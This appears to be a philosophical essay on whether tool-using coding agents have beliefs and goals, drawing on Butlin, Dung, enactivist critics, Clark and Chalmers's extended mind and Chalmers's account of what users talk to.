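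These verdicts concern systems from 2023 and earlier, and a current coding agent should pass more easily than the ChatGPT of that time. *AI Agentic Programming* (2025) describes agents that change what they do in response to compiler errors and failed tests. Developers can also reward a model for the outcome of a whole task, which addresses Butlin's reservation about single prompts. But some useful behaviour still comes from the designers. Running tests because the harness's instructions require it is weak evidence of agency, much weaker than working out what an undocumented tool is good for and then using it at the right moments.

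Butlin thinks desire requires more than having a goal that guides behaviour. He borrows an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a character called Radioman has an urge to turn on radios. Together with his beliefs, the urge causes him to turn them on, but he sees no value in their being on, and the urge has no connection with his other concerns. If this urge isn't a genuine desire, then guiding behaviour isn't enough to make a goal a desire.

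Butlin adds two conditions. The first is that the system uses the goal in practical reasoning, so that its process for choosing actions succeeds or fails depending on whether those actions further the goal. A language model's original function was to predict tokens, and Butlin leaves open whether training has also given it the function of choosing actions that further a goal. The case that it has is stronger for a model whose developers rewarded it for completing tasks.

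The second condition is that the system acquires and revises its goals in ways that tend to make them coherent. People give up goals that keep conflicting, develop new interests through what they do, and sometimes decide on reflection that a desire is a bad one. The Smallville characters don't meet this condition, because their designers wrote their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories. Most current coding agents come little closer to meeting it, because the user provides the goal, which usually lasts only as long as the task. An agent may have more lasting tendencies, such as finishing what it starts and avoiding destructive commands. These tendencies come partly from training with a common reward signal, one of the processes Butlin mentions, but it's unclear how coherent they are.

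Belief may not need desires as rich as this. Radioman has to notice that a radio is off before he turns it on, and it would be strange to say he doesn't believe it's off just because his urge to turn it on isn't a proper desire. But he also has ordinary desires, and a creature with only the urge would be more like a thermostat. A coding agent falls somewhere between the two. Its main goal is borrowed, but it forms many subgoals and can use the same information for all of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that on Stalnaker's theory even a simple system trained by rewards could have beliefs, if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals.

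### Dung's five dimensions

Dung doesn't draw a single line between agents and everything else. He grades systems on five dimensions, and one system may rank above another on planning but below it on autonomy. His examples were mostly chatbots, game-playing programs and language models without tools, so his verdicts need updating for a coding agent:

| Dimension | What it measures | Dung on earlier systems | A current coding agent |
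|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in varied situations and despite disturbances | Language models have the goal of predicting text accurately | Keeps trying to get a server running after different kinds of failure |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | ChatGPT starts only when prompted | Usually starts with a request, though a harness can start it on a schedule; learns within a task from what it reads |
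| Efficacy | Affecting the world without somebody else's intervention | Language models without tools have none | Changes files and running programs, often under supervision |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | A chatbot that carries nothing between conversations can plan very little | Plans and revises long series of steps, and can save notes for later sessions |
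| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on them as reasons | Some systems trained by rewards might conceivably have the beliefs | Can write down and revise reasons, which may or may not guide its actions |

The biggest changes are in efficacy and planning. Millière and Buckner, drawing on Dung, conclude that language models are more like passive tools than actors that start things themselves. Their survey dates from 2026, but this description fits a chat model much better than an agent that repairs a server overnight. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also concluded that the models of their time weren't agents yet, but allowed that adding tools and a suitable architecture might change this.

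The last dimension can't help decide whether an agent has beliefs, because Dung's definition of it already includes having beliefs. The definition also requires reflection, since in Dung's view reasons belong to a system if it can consider them as reasons and endorse or reject them. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) had argued that a system trained by rewards may act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to search ahead, but Dung counts this only as goal-directed control.

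A coding agent's written reasoning may be weak evidence of such reflection, because Millière and Buckner report that the logical validity of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is right. Reflection is in any case a high standard for belief, and Ramsey's chicken wouldn't meet it, since it doesn't examine its reasons for avoiding a caterpillar.

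Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine agency because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. This describes a chess program better than a coding agent, which can take on a goal that somebody typed a minute ago. The goal is still the user's, but people work towards borrowed goals too. An accountant who files a client's tax return has her own beliefs about the deadline, even though the goal is the client's. A critic can reply that she took on the goal for her own reasons, such as needing the money, and that the agent has no such reasons.

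### The enactivist objection

Enactivists make a deeper version of this reply. They hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive, and that a system without such activity has no goals of its own. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson compare language models to maps and abacuses. A traveller uses a map to get home, but the map has no knowledge of the route and no goal of getting there.

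Goddu and colleagues argue that prediction can't teach a system about causes. Someone who sees green, yellow and red lights appear on a wall, over and over in that order, can predict the next colour without knowing that there's a traffic light outside, or what would change the sequence. They hold that no amount of such prediction could give this person the idea of making something happen, and that children get this idea from their own and other people's goal-directed actions. Crediting a language model with knowledge would therefore take three leaps of faith: that a model of something can become the thing it models, that detecting statistical patterns can provide causal knowledge, and that language models are agents at all.

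Tools should help with the traffic light, because an agent that could switch it off would find out whether the colours on the wall disappeared. The server agent intervened in a similar way when it moved the server to port 8080 and back. Goddu and colleagues could still object that language models perform only our tasks, not their own. So once a model has tools, their argument has to rely more on denying that it is an agent than on the claim about prediction.

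Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues made a related argument in 2024 about what they call passive AI. An animal has to predict how its movements will change what it senses, because its survival depends on controlling these changes. Its movements constantly test these predictions, but generative AI systems learn their models passively from data and so miss this training in control. Rewarding a model for the results of its own tool calls would provide some of this training, but the model still wouldn't have a life to sustain. *Large Models of What?* (2024) extends the enactivist argument to language itself, which it treats as a way of acting that needs a body, participation with others, and precariousness. Its main example is "algospeak", a way of speaking that people have developed in heavily controlled online spaces, where the stakes can be high.

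Barandiaran and Almendros give the most detailed enactivist account of what language models lack. They set three conditions for agency and illustrate them with a bacterium:

- Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A bacterium makes its own membrane and the chemical network inside it.
- Normativity: sustaining itself makes some things good for the system and others bad. Sugar feeds the bacterium, and some other chemicals would destroy it.
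- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its behaviour, and it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings by its own norms. The bacterium swims towards more sugar.

Barandiaran and Almendros need the last condition because a nurse's care may be exactly what a hospital patient's body needs without being the patient's action. They also think people's habits sustain one another and together form identities with norms of their own, such as being a philosopher who wants to write a good paper, so they don't trace every human goal back to food or safety.

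On this account, ChatGPT fails the first condition because people maintain it and its own activity doesn't produce it. It fails the second because its standards come from the people who train it. It partly fails the third because it responds only when prompted. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that tools, memory and planning bring a system closer to meeting the third condition, and they describe tools as defining the "bodies" of these agents. But they think such additions can't meet the first two. Adding tools to a trained model therefore lets it change things without making any of the changes good or bad for it. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, similarly distinguish "agentic" systems, which give an impression of agency, from "agential" ones, which produce and maintain themselves. They think only living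 things are currently agential.

Some of the evidence for this view is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros write that language models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. Current agents often change course after an error message, with no person involved. An enactivist can accept this and still say the error wasn't bad for the agent.

### Whether belief needs bodily stakes

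Functionalists define mental states by what those states do, so in principle a mind could be made of anything with the right organisation. Dung argues that an account of agency shouldn't rule out artificial agents in advance. Otherwise, a machine that worked and behaved exactly like a person would not be an agent, which he finds implausible.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that beliefs require living cells, but a weaker one to Barandiaran and Almendros. They set conditions on how a system is organised, not on what it's made of, and they leave room for new forms of agency in digital systems. A functionalist therefore has to show that belief doesn't depend on self-maintenance as one of its functions.

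Two coding agents could have the same model and harness but different stakes. The first agent's owner pays for its computing, while the second has to earn the money for its own and will shut down permanently if the money runs out. Both read "port = 9090" and then use the number in the same ways. If stakes are necessary for belief, perhaps only the second agent believes that the server is on port 9090. But the stakes don't change how either agent uses the number, which suggests that stakes aren't part of what makes something a belief about a port.

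An enactivist could answer that neither agent has beliefs, because paying bills isn't the same as producing oneself, and somebody else built the second agent and chose what would shut it down. This answer is consistent, but it makes the risk of being shut down less important than it first seemed. The enactivist is now relying on a special kind of self-production, and needs a separate argument to connect it with beliefs about ports.

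In humans, the connection between belief and having something at stake isn't obvious. Most people who believe that Saturn has rings have nothing at stake in it, and someone who no longer cares whether she lives still knows what day it is. Enactivists can reply that these people can form such beliefs only because they developed as living bodies with needs. That may be how belief arose in animals, but it doesn't show that belief can't arise in another way.

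Stakes do provide a clear sense in which an action can go wrong for the one who acts. A chicken that eats a poisonous caterpillar gets sick. If the agent fails to start the server, the user is worse off, but it's hard to see how the agent is. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus defines belief much as Stalnaker does, but mentions a believer's "desires and needs". On her account, needs can supply goals, but it doesn't follow that all goals come from needs. A functionalist can say that an action fails if it doesn't bring about the state the system was working towards, whether or not the system suffers.

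Whether a language model has beliefs therefore depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal only has to direct behaviour flexibly, a coding agent has goals and probably has beliefs about the files it works on. If goals have to matter to the system because it sustains itself, current agents have none, and more tools won't give them any.

### The file that was safe to delete

Even with a generous view of goals, it can be hard to tell which of an agent's states is its belief. Suppose a coding agent has to free disk space. It finds a large database file, searches for programs that use it, finds none, and writes that the file is safe to delete. Then it copies the file to a second disk before deleting the original. Its statement suggests that it believes the file is safe to delete, but the backup suggests that it doesn't.

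One possibility is that the agent is confident but not certain. Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe things by the bets they would accept, and making a backup is like paying for a small bet against oneself. Let q be the agent's degree of belief that nobody needs the file, L the cost of losing the file if somebody does, and c the cost of copying it. The backup is worth making if

(1 − q)L > c.

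If rebuilding the file would take 50 hours and copying it would take one minute, the backup is worthwhile whenever q is below about 0.9997. An agent that was 99% sure should still make the copy. On this explanation, the agent has a single high-confidence belief that is consistent with both the sentence and the backup.

But the harness's instructions might require a backup before every deletion, in which case the copy is no evidence of doubt about this file. The agent might also write "safe to delete" because engineers usually write this after such a search, while the state that guides its commands treats the file as possibly important. Or "safe" might mean safe as long as there's a copy, so that the sentence and the backup don't conflict. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by changing the evidence and the cost of copying:

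| Explanation | If the evidence that nobody needs the file gets stronger | If copying the file would take many hours |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Backups become less common | The agent deletes the file without a copy |
| A rule about backups | Backups stay equally common | The agent makes the copy anyway, or doesn't delete the file |
| A stock phrase that hides real doubt | Backups become less common, but the agent called the file safe even when the evidence was weak | The agent keeps the file or makes the copy, while still calling the file safe |
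| "Safe" means safe with a copy | The agent starts to call the file safe even without a copy | The agent stops calling the file safe unless it can make a copy |

These patterns would be informative only if they held when the request was worded differently. If the phrase were a stock one, then on Stalnaker's account we would identify the belief mainly by what the agent does with the file. Writing the sentence is also an action, but it would be only one among many and would fit badly with the others.

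The results might not support any one explanation. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats a being as a borderline believer if it has only some of the dispositions that normally go with belief. He includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an agent that couldn't have such experiences would be a borderline believer at best. One could treat a single belief the same way. If the agent calls the file safe, backs it up whatever the evidence, and still warns other users not to touch it, there may be no definite answer to whether it believes the file is safe.

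The sentence can also guide action later, whatever led the agent to write it. Suppose the harness saves it in a notes file, and a week later the second disk is full. In a new session, the agent reads that the file is safe to delete and removes the backup without searching again. The sentence now functions as a belief in the agent's behaviour, even if the agent made the backup because it had doubts about the file.

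## Whether the believer is the model or the whole system

One session wrote in a notes file that the database file was safe to delete, and a week later another session of the same model removed the backup. Only the notes file carried information between the two sessions. Writing the note didn't change the model's weights, and neither session was running for most of the week. So if anything believed all week that the file was safe to delete, it wasn't the weights or either session alone.

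At least four things could be the believer:

- The weights, which every copy of the model shares.
- One running conversation, which is the model at work on a single growing text.
- The model with its harness and memory files, which can last through many conversations.
- The model with its harness, memory files and tools.

Shanahan argues that the language model itself is not a believer. When a system consults Wikipedia, he thinks the larger system gains access to the world but the language model inside it does not. He considers it a category mistake to confuse knowing which words tend to follow which with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He allows that it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs.

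However, one part of a system can have access to the world through other parts. The brain region that recognises faces depends on the eyes for all its input, but it may still hold the state that represents who is in the room. Similarly, the larger system might gain the contact with the world while one part of it holds the resulting belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of a tool-using system bears the content: the base model, the temporary state of the whole scaffold, a planning module, or the tool-using loop over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories and functions. In the server example, training may have given the weights a general function of carrying port numbers from files to commands, while the number 9090 is only in the transcript.

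The choice matters more as developers move abilities out of the weights. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how developers now put memory, expertise and rules for interaction into files and programs around the model. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that anyone who credits an AI with mental states needs a hypothesis about what "it" refers to across copies, restored versions and rebuilt contexts. But evidence about the mental states can also help refine that hypothesis, so researchers can study behaviour before settling what "it" refers to.

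### The systems reply to Searle

The claim that the believer is the whole system is older than language models. It is the systems reply to Searle's Chinese room argument. According to that reply, the man in the room is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the understanding belongs to the man, the rule book and the batches of symbols together.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders reply that a system running inside something can have properties that its host lacks. For example, a computer can run a program that imitates another computer, and the imitation can crash while the host keeps working.

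Searle's answer is also harder to apply to an agent with tools. The man can memorise every rule and note, but to find out which port a server will be using tomorrow, he has to use something outside his head. Searle could put him between the camera and the motors, as he did with the robot, but then the man is again only one part of the system. Searle therefore can't dismiss the larger system by fitting all of it inside one person, though this doesn't show that the system understands anything.

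### Chalmers on what we talk to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users are talking to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition that a system quasi-believes something if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers doesn't claim that quasi-belief is belief. He says a system needs little to have such states, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. The concept is still useful here because one can ask which thing has the quasi-beliefs without first choosing a theory of belief.

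*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for rejecting the simpler candidates. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that need never run on any computer, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. He rejects the hardware because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may serve many conversations at once.

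That leaves the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever hardware it uses. Being spread over many machines doesn't make it unreal. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts Chalmers's comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which runs on servers around the world, but customers can still put things in it.

But a service may also switch a conversation from one model to another halfway through, and the user would normally think she was still talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each receives the previous one's conversational history as context. Congdon objects that a harness could in principle swap models after every token, and he expects the text would still be coherent. He thinks that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens.

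Under Chalmers's definition, a new session that receives only a notes file seems to begin a new thread, because it doesn't receive the earlier conversation. If so, one thread backed up the database file and another removed the backup, so nothing changed its mind about the file. It is less clear whether the same thread continues when a harness replaces a long transcript with a summary.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists even through an ordinary conversation. He thinks the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next too weakly for a single mind to span them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks attention. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors that later steps can search and draw on. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, across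 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin take this as a reason to prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

Birch could answer that the text and the weights determine the stored vectors, so a server can delete the vectors and recompute them with practically no effect on the output. Beckmann and Butlin can reply that the relevant fact is how later steps use earlier ones, not whether somebody could rebuild the connection between them. If they are right, a result the agent read ten minutes ago affects the current step through a much richer connection than a sentence in last week's notes does.

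### Otto's notebook and an agent's notes

The best-known argument that notes can be part of a mind comes from Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered.

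Clark and Chalmers reject the possible objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. They answer that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of nearly everything he does, just as it would to explain Inga's actions by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks there. Since the two men differ only in their notebooks, Clark and Chalmers conclude that part of what makes up their beliefs is outside their heads.

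Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing, and an agent's memory file has them to varying degrees.

Constancy means that when the notebook contains something relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it. Many agents fall short of this. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave agents a memory store for a trip-planning task in which the early messages dropped out of the model's input. The agents recalled none of five facts without the store and an average of 3.6 to 4.8 with it, depending on the model. Every fact they missed when they had the store was in it, but they read it only once per run. They saved up to 17 items, and that one reading returned at most eight.

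Direct availability means that Otto can get the information without difficulty. Khan and Lipizzi interpret this as speed. They gave an agent a fixed amount of time per turn to check whether it had already done something. The agent repeated none of 12 actions when the store returned results almost instantly, but an average of 7.2 when each result took an extra 110 milliseconds. This effect is partly built into the experiment, because at the slower speed the agent didn't have time for even one check. But Clark and Chalmers think that someone with a slow connection to her own memory still has beliefs, provided she can get the information without a struggle.

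Automatic endorsement means that Otto accepts what he reads in the notebook. An agent does the same if it reads port 9090 in its notes and connects to 9090, but not if it connects to 8080 out of habit. *The Library Theorem* (2026) counts a model with a file system as a new cognitive system only if the model consults the files and treats them as authoritative, rather than ignoring them because it "already knows" the answer.

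Past endorsement means that the information is in the notebook because Otto consciously accepted it earlier. Nobody knows whether an agent can consciously accept anything, but Clark and Chalmers doubt that this condition is necessary. A weaker version requires only that the agent wrote the note because it had found something out. The note about the database file qualifies, since the agent wrote it after a search.

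A memory file can come close to Otto's notebook if the harness loads it every time and the model acts on it. But Otto already has beliefs, and the argument shows only that some of them are partly outside his head, not that adding a notebook to something with no beliefs would produce a believer. Clark and Chalmers do think information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and a functionalist can apply that test to the agent without assuming it already has beliefs. Someone who thinks belief needs a living body can accept everything they say about Otto and still deny that the agent believes what is in its notes.

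### Digital Andy

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) applied the idea of the extended mind to a real system in *ChatGPT, extended*. They collected 58 of Andy Clark's publications, about 980,000 words, and stored them in a database as 7,931 paragraphs. When a user asks a question, an app finds the 20 paragraphs closest to it in meaning and puts them in a prompt for GPT-3.5. Digital Andy is their name for the model together with the retrieved text.

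The model answered the same 20 questions with and without retrieval. Without retrieval, it didn't recognise Clark's term "wideware", and it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origin. It answered both questions correctly with retrieval, but also without it when prompted to impersonate Clark, so some of his work was probably in its training data.

If the answer is already in the model's weights, the database may add nothing. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem. They reply that Inga could use a notebook even for facts she remembers, and that people who can multiply in their heads still use paper. The retrieved text matters if it influences the answer, and sometimes it clearly did. For example, the model correctly answered a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when the app retrieved the paragraph that mentioned her.

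They take the agency problem more seriously. Otto decides to open his notebook, but the app, not the model, searches Digital Andy's database. The whole process begins and ends with the app, so one could just as well say that the model extends the app. The paper concludes that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system. This is the view of the lead author, Paul Smart, and the three authors disagree about how much the agency problem matters. Newer systems may avoid this problem because the model itself can decide to search.

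On this standard, an agent that requests its own searches resembles Otto, while one whose harness loads its notes automatically resembles Digital Andy. But automatic loading is also the surest way to meet the constancy condition, so that condition conflicts with the agency requirement. The agency requirement is probably too strict, since people remember much without deciding to recall it, and those memories are still their own. The problem also arises only if the believer is the model alone, because a believer that includes the harness loads its own notes.

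### The boundary dilemma

Counting tools as part of the believer seems to undermine the argument that they provide contact with the world. If the search engine is part of the believer, consulting it is more like remembering than like looking at something. Clark and Chalmers wrote that, from the standpoint of the larger system, the flow of information from Otto's notebook to his brain is "not perceptual at all". If the search engine is outside the believer, the believer receives only the text that the search engine returns. Either way, the believer seems to have contact only with text, not with the things the text is about.

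A language model's use of a search engine can involve contact with the world whether or not the search engine is part of the believer. If it is, the larger system still meets the world where the search engine collects pages from websites, just as a person's visual contact with the world happens where light enters the eye, not where a signal passes from the eye to the brain. If the search engine is outside the believer, the believer receives only text, but some text, such as a server's error message, depends directly on the state of the world. Many search results only relay what someone else has written, but that is true wherever we draw the believer's boundary.

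The dilemma does show that the boundary of the believer has to stay the same throughout an argument. Someone who counts the search engine as part of the believer, to credit the believer with everything on the web, can't also say that each search teaches it something new.

In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers considers the strongest objection to the extended mind to be that a mind ends where perception and action begin. He now admits that the remark about perception was a stretch, because Otto obviously sees his notebook. He compares Otto with Diva, an example of Clark's, who loses the ability to divide after a brain injury and regains it when doctors connect a silicon circuit to her brain. Even many opponents of the extended mind accept the circuit as part of her mind. Chalmers suggests that they object to the notebook because Otto has to look at it. He replies that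 Otto's beliefs explain his actions in the same way as Inga's, whether or not the information comes through perception.

For language models, perception gives almost no guidance about where the believer ends. Notes, tool results, the user's messages and the model's own earlier words all arrive as tokens. If receiving tokens counts as perception, the model perceives even the sentence it has just written, so the transcript is outside the believer and the believer lasts for only a single token.

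A better way to draw the boundary is by what the system controls and relies on:

| Item | Who controls its contents | How the agent uses it | Part of the believer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that only the agent writes | The agent | Acts on them, often without checking | Plausibly |
| Code interpreter | Its developers, though the agent writes the programs | Relies on it for calculations | Perhaps, as a skill more than a belief |
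| Search engine | The search company and the owners of websites | Often accepts its results | Probably not |
| The server's port setting | The agent, the user and other programs | Reads it and changes it | No, it is what the belief is about |

If relying on a source were enough to make its contents an agent's beliefs, too much would count as belief, since agents often accept search results that they shouldn't. Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail their conditions unless someone was unusually dependent on it and unusually trusting, and some agents are both. Critics call this problem "cognitive bloat", because it would imply that we believe everything on Google. Chalmers replies that the past-endorsement condition could exclude much of this. Most pages that a search engine could return would fail the condition because the agent has never accepted them, but notes that the agent wrote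 itself could still pass.

If control alone decided what belongs to the believer, the server would also count, because the agent can change its port. The note "port 9090" can be false, because the server may be set to a different port. But if the server were part of the believer and its port setting counted as a belief, that belief could never be mistaken, since the setting would also be the fact the belief was about. So the boundary of the believer has to leave out whatever would make the belief true or false.

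Even then, the system's boundary isn't sharp. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, asks whether all of Python belongs to a system that can run it, and suggests counting only the parts involved in a particular operation. That works for explaining how the system does a sum, but less well for a belief that is supposed to last all week, because a web page would be part of the system only while the agent was using it. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw an AI's boundary, including around the instance, the model or the persona.

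### Two harnesses, one model

Suppose two agents run on the same model and their users ask about the same server. One harness gives its agent the current configuration file, which lists port 9090. The other gives its agent only an old backup, which lists 7070. If the weights are the believer, they believe both that the server uses 9090 and that it uses 7070. It is much simpler to say that the two agents are separate believers and that the one with the backup is wrong.

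But the agents wouldn't disagree about everything. Both would probably say that many web servers use port 8080. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of this kind of overlap between instances, where an instance is a model with a particular text in its input. Evidence about one instance's beliefs helped to predict another instance of the same model, but evidence from the same instance generally worked better, sometimes much better. Instances may therefore share general beliefs that come from the weights and differ in what they have found out since.

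Besides affecting what the agent finds out, the harness can affect whether it corrects its errors. If one harness makes its agent verify every port number and another doesn't, the first agent will give up a false number that the second keeps. On a view that defines belief by dispositions, this difference is a reason to count the harness as part of the believer.

### A memory file that somebody else has changed

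Suppose an agent correctly writes "port 9090" in its notes, and overnight somebody changes this to "port 7070". Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had tampered with in his notebook, and they don't give a definite answer. Their first three conditions suggest that the agent now believes the port is 7070, since it will read the note and act on it, but the past-endorsement condition suggests that it doesn't, because the agent never accepted that number.

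Suppose somebody else changes a line in an agent's notes overnight, making it false. If the notes are part of the believer, the edit immediately replaces one of its beliefs and leaves no evidence of the change. If the notes are outside the believer, the agent acquires the false belief only when it reads the file in the morning. The second description fits better if the boundary depends on what the agent controls, because the agent didn't write the changed line.

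An experiment could show how much an agent's own notes work like memory. Researchers could put the same false port number in the agent's notes in some runs and in a stranger's document in others, then count how often the agent checks the server before acting. If it checks less often when the number is in its notes, it treats them as something closer to memory. If it checks equally often in both cases, it treats its notes like any other document, however reliably the harness loads them.

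### Tools switched off, and a brain without senses

Suppose an agent reads in the configuration file that the port is 9090, and its user then switches off all its tools. The agent still answers 9090 in the same conversation. If Shanahan's condition required an agent to be able to update its beliefs at every moment, this agent would lose its belief as soon as the tools stopped working, even though it would still give the same answers about the port.

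That would be too strict for people as well. Clark and Chalmers point out that Inga doesn't lose her belief about the museum when she falls asleep, and that Otto doesn't lose his when he leaves his notebook behind to shower. In a more extreme case, a surgeon cuts every nerve that carries signals into a woman's brain and keeps the brain alive. She presumably still believes her car is in the garage. If somebody moves the car, her belief becomes false and she has no way to find out.

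Defenders of text-only models can rightly use this case to argue that belief doesn't require live contact. But the woman is much more like the agent with its tools switched off than like a text-only model. Her belief came from parking her car, and the agent's came from reading the server's file, while a text-only model has never received anything from this server. A text-only model is more like Izzy, who knows only what people write to him, and it is far less obvious what he would believe about where a particular car is.

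The woman's eyes helped her form the belief about her car, but she can keep it without them. In the same way, tools could give an agent its beliefs without being part of the believer. If the user switched the tools back on but deleted the transcript and the notes, the agent would go back to guessing 8080, even though its weights and tools were intact.
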